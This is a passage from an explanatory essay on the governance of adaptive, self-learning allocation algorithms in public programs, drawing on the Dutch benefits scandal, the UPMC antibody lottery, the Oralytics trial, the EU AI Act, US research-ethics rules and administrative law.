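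Amnesty calls the model "self-learning," meaning that it adjusted its calculations from experience without a programmer writing each change. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. A self-learning model in this sense does not necessarily explore, as a bandit algorithm does when it selects some families in order to learn about them. Amnesty still warned of a discriminatory feedback loop, in which checking one group more closely would uncover more of its mistakes and so raise that group's scores.

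The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration needed to check whether applicants had a legal right to the benefit, but the authority found that the administration could have done so without using nationality in the score. The authority judged the practice unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the administration had unnecessarily kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million for these and related violations.

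Officials stopped payments and demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause of the harm. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also criticized officials and courts for applying the law in a strict, all-or-nothing way, and criticized investigations that treated all of a childcare agency's clients as suspects. A more accurate model would still have sent some honest parents into that process.

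The accounts by Amnesty and the data protection authority do not establish how much foreign nationality raised an applicant's score, or how many families the model selected because of it. Officials who could not see the reasons for a score could not explain it to parents or notice that nationality was affecting it. Removing nationality from the model in 2018 ended its direct use, but other characteristics linked to nationality could still have affected the scores.

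### Auditing for harm without misusing sensitive data

An agency that holds no data on nationality or ethnicity cannot tell whether its system is harming a group. An official might still conclude from the Dutch case that an agency should not hold such data. Staff can misuse it, hackers can steal it, and people who have suffered discrimination have good reason not to hand it over. But leaving a characteristic out of a model does not guarantee fair treatment. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research showing that criminal risk assessments that ignore gender overestimate the chance that women will reoffend, which may lead courts to detain more of them.

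The agency can separate the data it uses to make decisions from the data it uses to check them. A statistics office that already holds information on people's origins could match it to the agency's records and return only totals for each group. Caseworkers and the allocation system would never have access to information about an individual's origins. A total for a group of three people may still reveal something about each of them, so the office would have to withhold or combine some figures for small groups. It would also need a legal basis for matching the records.

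Where no such records exist, an independent body could ask a random sample of applicants to state their background voluntarily. If the system selects 10 percent of one group for checks and 5 percent of another, a survey of 1,000 people in each group would measure the 5-point gap to within about 2.3 points, which is enough to detect it. But if people who distrust the agency are less likely to answer, the survey may miss those with the worst experiences.

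Auditors can also estimate people's backgrounds from names or neighborhoods. This requires no new questions, but errors in the estimates tend to make gaps look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the auditor misclassifies 20 percent of each, selection rates of 10 and 5 percent would appear to be 9 and 6 percent, so a gap of 5 points would look like 3. Guessing people's ethnicity also raises some of the same objections as recording it.

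Because a learning system's rule changes, its auditor needs to know, for each group in each period, how many people received each option, how they fared, how many got an option the system ranked lower, and how precise the system's estimates were. Measuring the last two does not require knowing anyone's ethnicity at the time of the decision. The agency can store each person's assignment probabilities and the system's estimates, and the auditor can match them to group data later.

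## Consent, notice and refusal

An agency can treat every group fairly and still experiment on people without their knowledge. Patients normally enter a randomized trial only after an independent board has reviewed the plan and they have agreed to take part, and they may leave at any time. Job seekers and airline passengers often have none of these protections when a learning system allocates resources among them. Officials can sometimes lawfully avoid providing the protections by treating the system as ordinary administration. For some resources, individual consent would achieve little.

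### When administration counts as research

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A learning allocation system is systematic, so whether it counts as research depends on what its designers intend to do with the results. An employment office that uses them only to place its next applicants can classify the work as administration. If it also plans to publish which course works best for young people, so that other offices can copy it, the work looks like research. Applicants face the same lottery either way, so the definition is a poor guide to how much protection they need.

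In 2015, federal agencies proposed to declare certain quality-improvement and program-improvement activities "not research," but according to HHS, the final rule adopted neither proposal. The rule does exclude some activities, including disease surveillance by a public health authority. An American version of Greece's border testing would probably count as surveillance, even if it involved extensive experimentation. Studies of workplaces may also fall outside the rule, which protects only living individuals about whom researchers obtain information. The head of the agency makes the final decision on whether an activity is covered, and must decide in line with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. An agency that wants to run a system can therefore decide for itself whether the system needs outside review.

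Research that does need review goes to an institutional review board, which has at least five members, including one nonscientist and one person from outside the institution. Researchers must get the board's approval before they change a study, except to remove an immediate hazard. Read literally, this rule would require fresh approval every time a learning system changed its odds. It would be more workable for the board to approve the updating procedure, including its reward and probability floor, and to review any change to those.

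### The exemption for public benefit programs

A federal agency may be able to experiment with a benefit program without a review board's approval or anyone's consent, even when the experiment is research. Under 45 CFR 46.104(d)(5), projects that study or improve public benefit or service programs are exempt, including those that examine how people obtain benefits and how much they receive. The 2018 revision extended the exemption to research that agencies support as well as research they conduct, according to *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, a summary from the University of North Carolina. The exemption can apply to research on children, but not to research aimed at prisoners.

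The exemption followed a dispute over Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In 1976, a federal court halted an experiment that charged Georgia patients part of the cost of their care, because no review board had examined it. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1983) then removed the review requirement for most benefit programs. The department argued that state and federal officials already reviewed such projects and changed benefits as part of their normal work. It also argued that review boards had little to add because their expertise was in medical and behavioral research.

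Most of the roughly 50 comments on the proposal came from advocacy groups for people on benefits, and most opposed it. A presidential commission on medical ethics objected that officials' checks duplicated a board's only if the reviewers included people independent of the program's managers. It accepted that a consent requirement could easily frustrate social experiments, but wanted a board to decide when to waive it. The commission worried most about experiments that reduced some people's benefits while others in the same position kept theirs, and proposed excluding these from the exemption. The department refused, arguing that many projects, perhaps most, could be seen as reducing benefits in some way.

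This reply strengthens the commission's case, since independent review matters more if most projects could leave someone worse off. But the department also had a point. A government can cut benefits for all recipients without asking each one, so it seems odd to require consent to cut them for only half. One political difference is that a general cut affects enough people to provoke organized opposition, whereas people in a small group chosen at random may never learn that they belong to one. In a learning system, the group also changes with every batch.

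Under the 1983 rule, if the department found that a project endangered participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being, it could not spend federal money on the project without their written consent. The current exemption has no such clause. Its explicit condition is that the agency list the project publicly, which HHS guidance from 2022 confirms must happen before the agency involves anyone in it. Older HHS guidance also required a specific federal law authorizing the project and ruled out significant physical invasions or intrusions on privacy, but that guidance interprets the previous version of the rule.

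State and city programs generally do not qualify for the exemption, as the University of Alabama at Birmingham tells its researchers. If the Common Rule applies to such a project, an institutional review board must review it but can waive consent more easily than for most other research.

| Type of activity | Board review | Consent under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary administration or disease surveillance | No | Not required |
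| Exempt federal benefit-program research | No | Not required, but the agency must list the project first |
| State or local benefit-program research | Yes | Board may waive it if the research would otherwise be impracticable |
| Other research with a general waiver | Yes | Board may waive it only if, in addition, the risk is minimal and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare |
| Other nonexempt research | Yes | Required |

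A city could experiment with housing benefits without consent, even at more than minimal risk, if the review board judged the risk reasonable given the experiment's benefits and the knowledge gained.

Finland ran its basic income experiment of 2017 and 2018 under a special law, under which 2,000 randomly selected unemployed people received €560 a month. Participation was compulsory, so nobody consented individually, but elected representatives had debated and approved the experiment. Since 2003, Article 37-1 of France's constitution has also allowed laws and regulations to include experimental provisions for a limited purpose and time. Lawmakers in both countries can authorize a public experiment openly, without having to classify it as something else.

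### What people would need to know

When an agency does ask for consent, the Common Rule requires it to provide the information that a reasonable person would want. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, argues that this information is harder to convey when the odds of assignment change. Participants need to understand that a lottery will assign them, that earlier results have altered its odds, and that they may still get the option with the worse results so far. They also need to know that the evidence is provisional and may favor the wrong option.

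An employment office could explain most of this in a few sentences. It could tell applicants that a computer will draw their course at random, that the chance of getting course A is currently 80 percent because more of its earlier participants found work, and that this lead may disappear. Applicants may not understand the explanation, however. Sim cites considerable evidence that people in ordinary trials struggle to understand and remember what they have agreed to. He expects changing odds to make this worse, but acknowledges that clear evidence for this may be lacking.

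Participants often believe that a trial chooses their treatment to suit their own needs, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. Some researchers suggest that adaptive odds bring trials closer to what such patients expect. Sim replies that the odds follow average results, so telling people that the trial favors the better treatment may reinforce the mistake. A contextual bandit complicates this objection because it does use a person's characteristics. The office would have to explain that the system relies on results from similar people and may still choose a course partly to learn.

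Sim also argues that evidence strong enough to change the odds is presumably strong enough to share, both with new participants and with those already enrolled. The Common Rule similarly provides for telling participants, when appropriate, about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. But sharing the results can damage the experiment. People who learn their group is doing worse may drop out or lose heart, and staff who know which option is ahead may treat or assess participants differently.

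Knowing the odds could also lead people to wait for better ones. Suppose course A gets half of its participants into work and course B gets 40 percent. An applicant who joins when the two courses are equally likely has a 45 percent chance of finding work. If the chance of getting A will be 80 percent in ten weeks, waiting raises this to 48 percent, a gain of three percentage points that may not be worth ten weeks without training. Waiting makes more sense when the difference between the options is large and delay does little harm. As Sim points out, it also works only if other people enroll first, because the odds would never improve if everyone waited.

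An agency can avoid some of these problems by publishing limits on the odds instead of the latest odds. With a 10 percent floor and two courses, it can tell every applicant that the chance of each course is between 10 and 90 percent. That statement stays correct as the system learns, but it doesn't tell applicants which course is ahead, and many would want to know that most.

### The antibody trial in Pennsylvania

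The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a hospital group in Pennsylvania, assigned Covid-19 antibody treatments by lottery and let patients object after the draw instead of asking them to agree to the odds beforehand. It had several such treatments, all under emergency authorization and in unpredictable supply. Before the lottery, it already treated them as interchangeable, so patients got whichever one the local pharmacy had. From March 2021, in a trial called OPTIMISE-C19, software in the medical record checked local stock and drew a treatment at random. The odds started equal, and the plan was to raise them for treatments that did better at keeping patients alive and out of the hospital.

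UPMC's quality-improvement committee approved the trial. The University of Pittsburgh's review board accepted that the lottery was quality improvement, treated only the additional data collection and analysis as research, and required no further consent. The board's decision was reasonable because every patient was due to receive an authorized treatment, and local stock had previously determined which one they got. The same reasoning would not justify a lottery that decided whether patients got treatment.

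Prescribers had to review the fact sheets with each patient and explain that the patient could receive any of the authorized antibodies. Patients agreed verbally to treatment. They or their doctors could request a particular antibody, and UPMC granted the request if it had the drug. *Effectiveness of Casirivimab-Imdevimab and Sotrovimab During a SARS-CoV-2 Delta Variant Surge* (Huang, McCreary and colleagues, 2022) reports that 4,530 patients entered the lottery between July 14 and September 29, 2021, and 3,558 received an infusion. One patient asked for a different antibody. Another 437 declined treatment or could not be reached.

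Giving patients the right to choose therefore did the trial almost no harm. This does not show that patients understood or approved of the lottery, because they had little evidence for preferring one antibody to another. Interim results went to a separate statistical committee, which reported to UPMC's chief medical officer. The researchers ended this comparison early because of the Delta surge. At that point they calculated an 86 percent probability that sotrovimab was less effective, below their threshold for a conclusion. At infusion centers, 6 percent of patients on sotrovimab entered the hospital, compared with 3 percent on the alternative.

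On Sim's view, patients should have heard about such evidence as it emerged. Many might then have asked for the other antibody, and the comparison could have ended with even less certainty. An agency can tell people the latest results or let them choose freely, but if it does both, few may accept the option that is doing worse. Suppose an office assigns 10 percent of applicants to course B, the floor it has set, and nine in ten of them switch to A. Only 1 percent of applicants would then take B, and the floor would no longer protect the comparison.

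The trial is a better test of this form of consent than of adaptive odds. In its first months, the federal government halted supplies, which ended the comparison before the researchers had updated the odds. In the Delta phase, 2,454 patients received casirivimab-imdevimab and 1,104 received sotrovimab, but 1,162 of the first group went to sites that had no sotrovimab. The remaining patients divided fairly evenly, 1,292 to 1,104, so shortages affected who got which drug far more than learning did.

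### When refusal is costly or impossible

UPMC's patients could refuse random assignment and still get an antibody, but a job seeker who refuses to enter a lottery for scarce training places may get no training. The Common Rule requires researchers to promise that people who refuse will not lose benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled." Nobody is entitled to a scarce place, so the promise offers little protection. A signed consent form shows that the applicant wanted the training, but not that they would have agreed to the experiment if they could have got the training another way.

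The office could give objectors a separate lottery with equal odds. If 50 of 1,000 applicants for 300 places opted out, it could reserve 15 places for them and leave 285 for the other 950. Both groups would have an average chance of 30 percent. The arrangement works if few people use it or if the system only chooses between courses. If the system also gives some applicants better odds of a place than others, those who know that their odds are below 30 percent have a reason to leave. Their departure leaves fewer places for everyone else, which gives more people a reason to follow, until most applicants are in the lottery.

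A right to refuse would defeat the purpose of an audit. Suppose a tax agency selects 1,000 people at random, of whom 100 owe additional tax. If audits were voluntary, perhaps 80 percent of the compliant taxpayers would agree, but only 20 percent of those who owe. The agency would audit 740 people and find 20 who owed more, a rate of 2.7 percent instead of the true 10 percent. The fair protections for honest taxpayers are a light procedure and a clear statement that they were chosen at random, not on suspicion.

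Border testing is a little different, because a traveler can avoid it by staying home. The Greek arrival form asked for only a few personal details, and Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* notes that these did not include an itinerary. Travelers who tested positive went into quarantine while officials traced their contacts.

The article explains what Greece asked travelers but not what it told them about the algorithm. Collecting little data protects privacy, but people can still be part of an experiment without knowing it. The arrival form would have been a convenient place to explain that a computer would choose whom to test and would select some people mainly to learn about infection rates where they came from. Publishing the exact odds of being tested would have been less wise because they varied by point of entry, so someone trying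 to avoid a test could have chosen a different port.

### Why people object to experiments

Officials may avoid giving notice because they expect complaints. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found some basis for this fear in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions when inserting a catheter. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director would put up posters in every procedure room. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one method or the other, then adopt whichever saved more lives.

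Participants often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy on its own. The pattern appeared in nine subject areas, including health care and poverty reduction, and was just as strong among people with more education and scientific knowledge. It persisted when there was no reason to prefer either policy. It also persisted when every version of the scenario treated people unequally and at random, so a dislike of unequal treatment cannot fully explain it.

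Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) offered a different interpretation in *Critical Condition*. In their studies of corporate experiments, people did not dislike an experiment more than they disliked the worst policy in it. Average ratings can hide this. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, while the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the experiment by the policy they like less, it averages 2, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself.

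In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had the same people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. Some people objected to the experiment after approving of both policies. However, Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) concluded that *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. People therefore raise this objection in some settings, but agencies cannot assume they will face it.

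These studies concerned fixed comparisons, and people may feel differently about odds that shift toward the better option. Legocki and colleagues cite a study in which people were more willing to join a hypothetical trial if it adapted the odds. An agency could test its explanation on likely applicants before launch. If they object mainly to one of the options, the agency should reconsider that option. If they assume experts already know which option works, the agency can explain why experts are unsure.

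### Substitutes for individual consent

Public notice is the cheapest substitute for consent, and the federal exemption already requires it. ASPE, the planning and evaluation office at HHS, publishes its list online with a title and abstract for each project, such as a review of how social services moved online during the pandemic. Journalists and advocacy groups could learn from a similar entry that a learning system exists, but the rule does not require the agency to state the reward, the floor or who will be subject to exploration. Few applicants will search a federal website, so the agency should also put a short explanation on the application form.

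Consultation can reveal problems while there is still time to fix them. US rules for some emergency medical research, where patients may be unconscious, require researchers to consult representatives of the affected communities and to publish their plans in advance. An employment office could do something similar before choosing its algorithm's reward. In the Jordan experiment, group discussions revealed goals that the reward left out. But consultation is not consent, because the agency usually decides whom to invite and whether to follow their advice, and people who will need the program next year may not know they have a stake in it.

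Approval by elected representatives carries more authority, especially for audits and other burdens that nobody can refuse. Finland's parliament was able to examine a fixed payment and a fixed selection rule, but the odds of selection in a learning system will change after the vote. Lawmakers would therefore need to approve the reward, the limits on the odds and an end date, and require a new vote to change any of them. Even then, a majority may approve an experiment that mainly burdens a minority, so the checks on how each group fares are still needed.

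An appeal gives an individual a remedy that a vote or a public notice cannot. Losing a fair draw is not an error, but a person may be able to show that the system used a wrong record, put them in the wrong group or overlooked an urgent need. The agency could then offer them a place in the next round. Appeals tend to favor people with time, confidence and good advice, and nobody can appeal against a system they have never heard of. When the agency gives people its decision, it therefore has to tell them that the system exists and how to challenge it.

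## Rules, records and monitoring for a system that keeps changing

To answer an appeal, an agency has to show which rule it applied on the day of the decision and who approved it. A learning allocation system may have updated its rule 20 times since then. Officials cannot study every version before it takes effect, so they need to approve the procedure that produces them. They also need records of what the procedure did, and a monitor with the power to stop it.

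### Approving the procedure

Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that human review of a system's outputs comes too late, because officials settle the objective and the trade-offs when they authorize the system. He proposes setting limits beforehand on what a system may optimize, what data it may use, when it may act without a human decision, and when it must pause for review. Agencies could make these limits a condition of the vendor's contract. Santoro's article is an opinion piece built around an imaginary city, but its reasoning applies well to learning systems, because an official who sees only this week's allocation odds cannot tell whether the reward the system learns from is sensible.

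An employment office with two training programs, A and B, might fix the following before launch.

| Element | What the office specifies |
|---|---|
| Reward | Paid work six months after enrollment, according to payroll records |
| Update schedule | Every Monday, using results received by the previous Friday |
| Permitted inputs | Age, schooling, work experience and region |
| Probability floor | At least 10 percent for each program in every group |
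| Stopping conditions | Pause if a tenth of the results are missing, or if any group does clearly worse than under an equal lottery |
| Fallback rule | An equal lottery for the open places |

The system could then change the odds every week on its own, but any change to the table would need new approval. Different lines need different approvers. A statistician can judge whether weekly updates are too frequent, but officials who answer to the public should choose the reward, because that choice is political.

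Oralytics, a phone app that encourages dental patients to brush their teeth, had such a specification. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling to decide whether to send each patient a prompt. Prompts are not scarce, and a badly timed one does little harm, so the stakes were much lower than in most public programs. But the National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance, so before the team had any results, it had to specify how the algorithm would change.

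The reward at each decision was

$$R = Q - C$$

where *Q* measures how well the patient brushed and *C* is a penalty for sending a prompt that might make later prompts less effective. As Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, the penalty applied when a patient was already brushing well and had recently received many prompts. A further penalty applied above a set number of recent prompts, however well the patient brushed. The designers thus wrote a limit on pestering people into the goal itself.

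The team also fixed the curve that turned evidence into odds:

$$\rho(x) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{\left(1+c\,e^{-bx}\right)^{k}}$$

Here *x* is one plausible value for how much a prompt would help, and *b*, *c* and *k* set the shape of the curve ρ. The chance of a prompt is the average of ρ over all the plausible values. Ordinary Thompson sampling would count each value as 1 if the prompt helps and 0 if it doesn't. Because ρ rises gradually between a lower and an upper limit, a small change in the data makes only a small change in the chance of a prompt. If the limits were 20 and 80 percent, no result could push that chance outside that range. A review board can approve such a curve once, without knowing what the data will show.

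Before the trial, the team chose to pool all patients' results in one model instead of learning about each patient separately. In simulations the team ran afterwards, the average brushing score was 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 without, so committing to pooling in advance did not lower the average score.

### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose the employment office placed an applicant in program A on May 14, 2026. In November she still has no job and asks why she did not get program B. The office's record might contain these entries.

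| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule version | 19, in force from May 11 |
| Results the rule had learned from | In her group, 30 of 50 people found work after A and 20 of 40 after B |
| Inputs | Age 24, no diploma, no work experience, lives in the capital |
| Places open | Both programs |
| Assignment probability | 76 percent for A, 24 percent for B |
| Random draw | 0.58 |
| Staff override | None |
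| Outcome | No paid work on November 14 |

A reviewer could reconstruct the decision as follows:

1. Load version 19 of the rule and the results saved with it, not the current ones.
2. Compare the inputs with the applicant's form, and check that they put her in the right group.
3. Recompute the odds. With a uniform prior, these results give about an 83 percent probability that A is better. The office assigns a fifth of applicants evenly, so A's share is 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 76 percent.
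4. Apply the random draw. A number below 0.76 means program A, and hers was 0.58.
5. Confirm that both programs had places and that no caseworker changed the result.

The office followed its rule, but the data it used may have been wrong. Suppose it has since discovered that a faulty data transfer listed five people from program B as jobless when they had found work. Correcting the error gives B 25 successes out of 40, which lowers the probability that A is better to about 41 percent and A's share to 43 percent. A draw of 0.58 would then have sent the applicant to B.

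From the saved draws, the office can also identify the other people whom the error affected that week, who are the applicants in her group with draws between 0.43 and 0.76, about a third of the group. It can offer them places in B. Without the draws, it could tell them only that their odds had been wrong. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors may be easier to correct in formal systems than in informal ones, and this is an example, because nobody could rerun a caseworker's intuition with five facts changed.

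The correction is exact only for a single week. Different placements in May would have produced different results in November, which would have changed the odds after that. The office can simulate these later effects but cannot determine what they would have been.

For such a reconstruction, the office has to keep the original results as well as the corrected ones. If its software makes random draws without first calculating a probability, the office also needs the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its draws. The Oralytics team saved the seeds, the assignment probabilities, every version of the code and the raw sensor readings behind the reward. Trella and colleagues warn against planning to recompute such data later, because an update to a phone's operating system can force a change in the code during a trial.

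### Monitoring committees and reporting

Many clinical trials have a data-monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who examine the results while the trial is running and advise whether to continue, change or stop it. The British ECMO trial's committee advised the organizers to stop recruiting early. The researchers who treat patients usually do not see the interim results, because knowing them could influence whom they enroll.

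A public agency could adapt this arrangement. The committee would need a statistician and someone who speaks for applicants, and none of its members should report to the program's manager. The committee, but not caseworkers, would see the odds and results for each group. It would need to meet on a fixed schedule for as long as the system runs, whereas a trial's committee disbands when the trial ends. It should also be able to switch the system to its fallback rule, because a manager whose program looks successful may ignore advice to stop.

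A committee that watches only final outcomes will react slowly. Suppose the office places 100 people a week and assigns a tenth of them by equal lottery as a permanent comparison group. If about half of all applicants find work, measuring the difference between the lottery and the learning rule to within five percentage points would take roughly 43 weeks, plus another six months for the last results to arrive. The committee therefore also needs early signs of malfunction, such as missing results, odds outside the approved range or a sudden rise in overrides.

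The ACE statement (Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension), published in 2020, is a checklist for reporting adaptive trials. Researchers who follow it describe the planned adaptations and the information that would trigger them, then report which adaptations they made. They also report the interim results behind those decisions, the measures that kept those results confidential, and enough data to compare the people who enrolled at different stages. Robertson and colleagues point to the checklist as a remedy for the reporting gaps reviewers have found in response-adaptive trials.

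Comparing people across stages would be particularly useful to an employment office, because a change in who applies can look like a change in how well a program works. Researchers fill in the checklist once, when they publish, but an agency running a system with no end date would have to report regularly, for example every three months, and compare what the system did with what officials had approved.

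### What went wrong in the Oralytics trial

The Oralytics software checked itself for faults and emailed the engineers when it found one. The team had chosen a fallback for each kind of failure. Trella and colleagues list seven faults that occurred between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Fault | Patients affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down for two days in November | 23 | Each phone used the last schedule it had received |
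| The server went down for two days in January | 24 | Each phone used the last schedule it had received |
| The algorithm could not read its database, on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | A 50 percent chance of each prompt |
| Data on app use did not arrive, for six days and later for two | 1 each time | The algorithm left the affected data out of its updates |

The first fallback worked because every morning the system produced a schedule for the next 70 days, although it needed only that day's decisions. When the server failed, patients kept receiving prompts, and nobody had to improvise a change to the registered design.

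The engineers traced one failure to the trial's growth. As more patients joined, the algorithm requested data from another part of the system so often that it exceeded the request limit and received empty replies. Testing with a few patients would not have revealed this problem.

The automatic checks missed another problem, which clinic staff noticed when a dashboard showed that few patients had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working properly, but the software that passed its decisions to the phones had not waited long enough to receive those decisions and had sent blank schedules. Engineers fixed the fault on the next business day and recorded which patients and decisions it had affected.

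Trella and colleagues placed this fault in their lowest severity category, for problems that matter mainly to later analysis. A public agency should rank the same fault among the most serious if blank schedules meant that people missed a medical test or a training place, regardless of which piece of software caused it.

The monitoring also failed to prevent a loss of data. Because of an engineering error, the system saved the records of seven of the 79 patients incorrectly, and the researchers could not use them. The team had classed failing to save data among the most severe problems. If an agency lost records at a similar rate, about one person in eleven would have no way to check the decisions about them.

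### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but most of them do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Annex III covers several kinds of learning allocation system, including those that assign people to vocational training, those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and those that assess the health risk posed by people entering a country. Greece's border-testing system would therefore probably count as high-risk today. The annex does not list workplace inspections, and a recital says that tax authorities' administrative systems do not count as law-enforcement systems.

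A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which is a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone puts it into service. It needs another after a "substantial modification." CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that this means a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. (CERRE is a think tank, and its work in this series had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

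If every change counted as a substantial modification, a system that learned every week might need a new assessment every week. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online text, therefore excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The provider is the organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. *Annex 4* requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at the time of the original assessment.

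The employment office's specification could serve as such a description. It would cover moving program A's odds from 56 to 76 percent but not changing the reward from jobs to earnings. Many cases are less clear, such as CERRE's example of a company that retrains its hiring software on the past year's applications, slightly changing the software's accuracy for different groups. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to classify such changes.

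Providers have an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as possible, because a broad description saves them from new assessments. No outside body is likely to object beforehand, because under Article 43 providers of most Annex III systems, including those for training, benefits and border control, carry out the assessment themselves. A regulator can intervene later, but the Act does not require anyone independent to approve the limits within which a system will learn.

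An agency that buys a system can become its provider by modifying it substantially. The original supplier must then give the agency technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Approving each system separately can miss problems in how the systems interact. CERRE describes a hospital where one program's risk scores set the alarm thresholds in another. A planned update to the first could make the second less reliable, even if nobody changed the second. The same could happen if a benefits office used an employment office's scores.

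Article 15 of the Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A probability floor is one such measure, but the article does not mention floors or random checks, so a developer may choose a weaker measure.

To detect bias, an agency may need data on ethnicity or health that it could not normally use. The Digital Omnibus allows providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) to process such data when strictly necessary. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, and its recitals cite biased scoring tools that shut some groups out of public services. The organization must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and may not pass them to other parties. An outside auditor may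 therefore have to work with totals for each group.

The rules on existing systems leave a gap. If a public authority starts using a system before December 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply until August 2, 2030, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. The Act treats a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification, so planned learning would probably not count. A system launched in November 2027 could therefore learn for almost three years before it had to meet the requirements.

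The required retention period for logs may also be too short. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. An office that measures employment six months after a decision might delete the record of that decision just as the result arrives. It should keep each record until the result is in and the time for an appeal has passed.

### US federal law

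In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies on their own use of AI. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum allows waivers and exempts some small pilots, and it does not bind states or cities.

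Continuing monitoring suits a learning system better than a single approval. The exemption for pilots suits it less well, because a learning system explores most at the start, when it has the least data. Applicants in a pilot may therefore need the protections more than later applicants.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to show a rational connection between the facts they found and the choice they made. Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, not by ones its lawyers offer later. An agency that cannot reconstruct the rule it used may therefore be unable to defend a reasonable decision.

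In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court said that an agency that changes its policy must show that it knows it is changing course and has good reasons. Whether a weekly update counts as such a change is debatable. An agency could reply that its policy is the approved procedure, which has stayed the same. This reply is more convincing if the agency published the procedure, including its reward and limits, before the odds began to change.

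Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally do not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Workers at a dangerous site that an enforcement algorithm did not select would therefore find it hard to challenge that choice in court.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA needs a warrant to inspect a workplace if the owner refuses entry. The agency can get one by showing that it chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A written rule for how the algorithm learns could qualify as such a plan, but OSHA would have to show a judge the rule as it stood when the workplace was selected. Choosing a workplace at random so that the algorithm can learn may be easier to defend than choosing it for a high risk score, since a lottery is plainly neutral.

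### Rights over automated decisions

European data-protection law already gives individuals some rights that do not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A government may authorize such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article.

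An agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by having an employee click "approve." In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. By the same logic, an office whose caseworkers almost always follow the system's choice would probably be covered too.

People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." In a 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court said the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that an organization could explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

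This would give the applicant in the example a true but incomplete answer, that with a diploma she might have been in another group with different odds. But her group's odds of getting A had risen from 56 to 76 percent on May 11, three days before her placement, because of other people's results rather than her own data. Those people have privacy rights too, but the office could tell her how many people had succeeded in each program without identifying anyone.

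The right to human review also works differently when the decision includes a lottery. If reviewers moved everyone who complained to the program with the best results so far, they would undo the algorithm's exploration and favor people who complain. Reviewers should correct errors but leave the result of a fair draw in place, and the office should tell applicants this before the draw.

### Models from medicine

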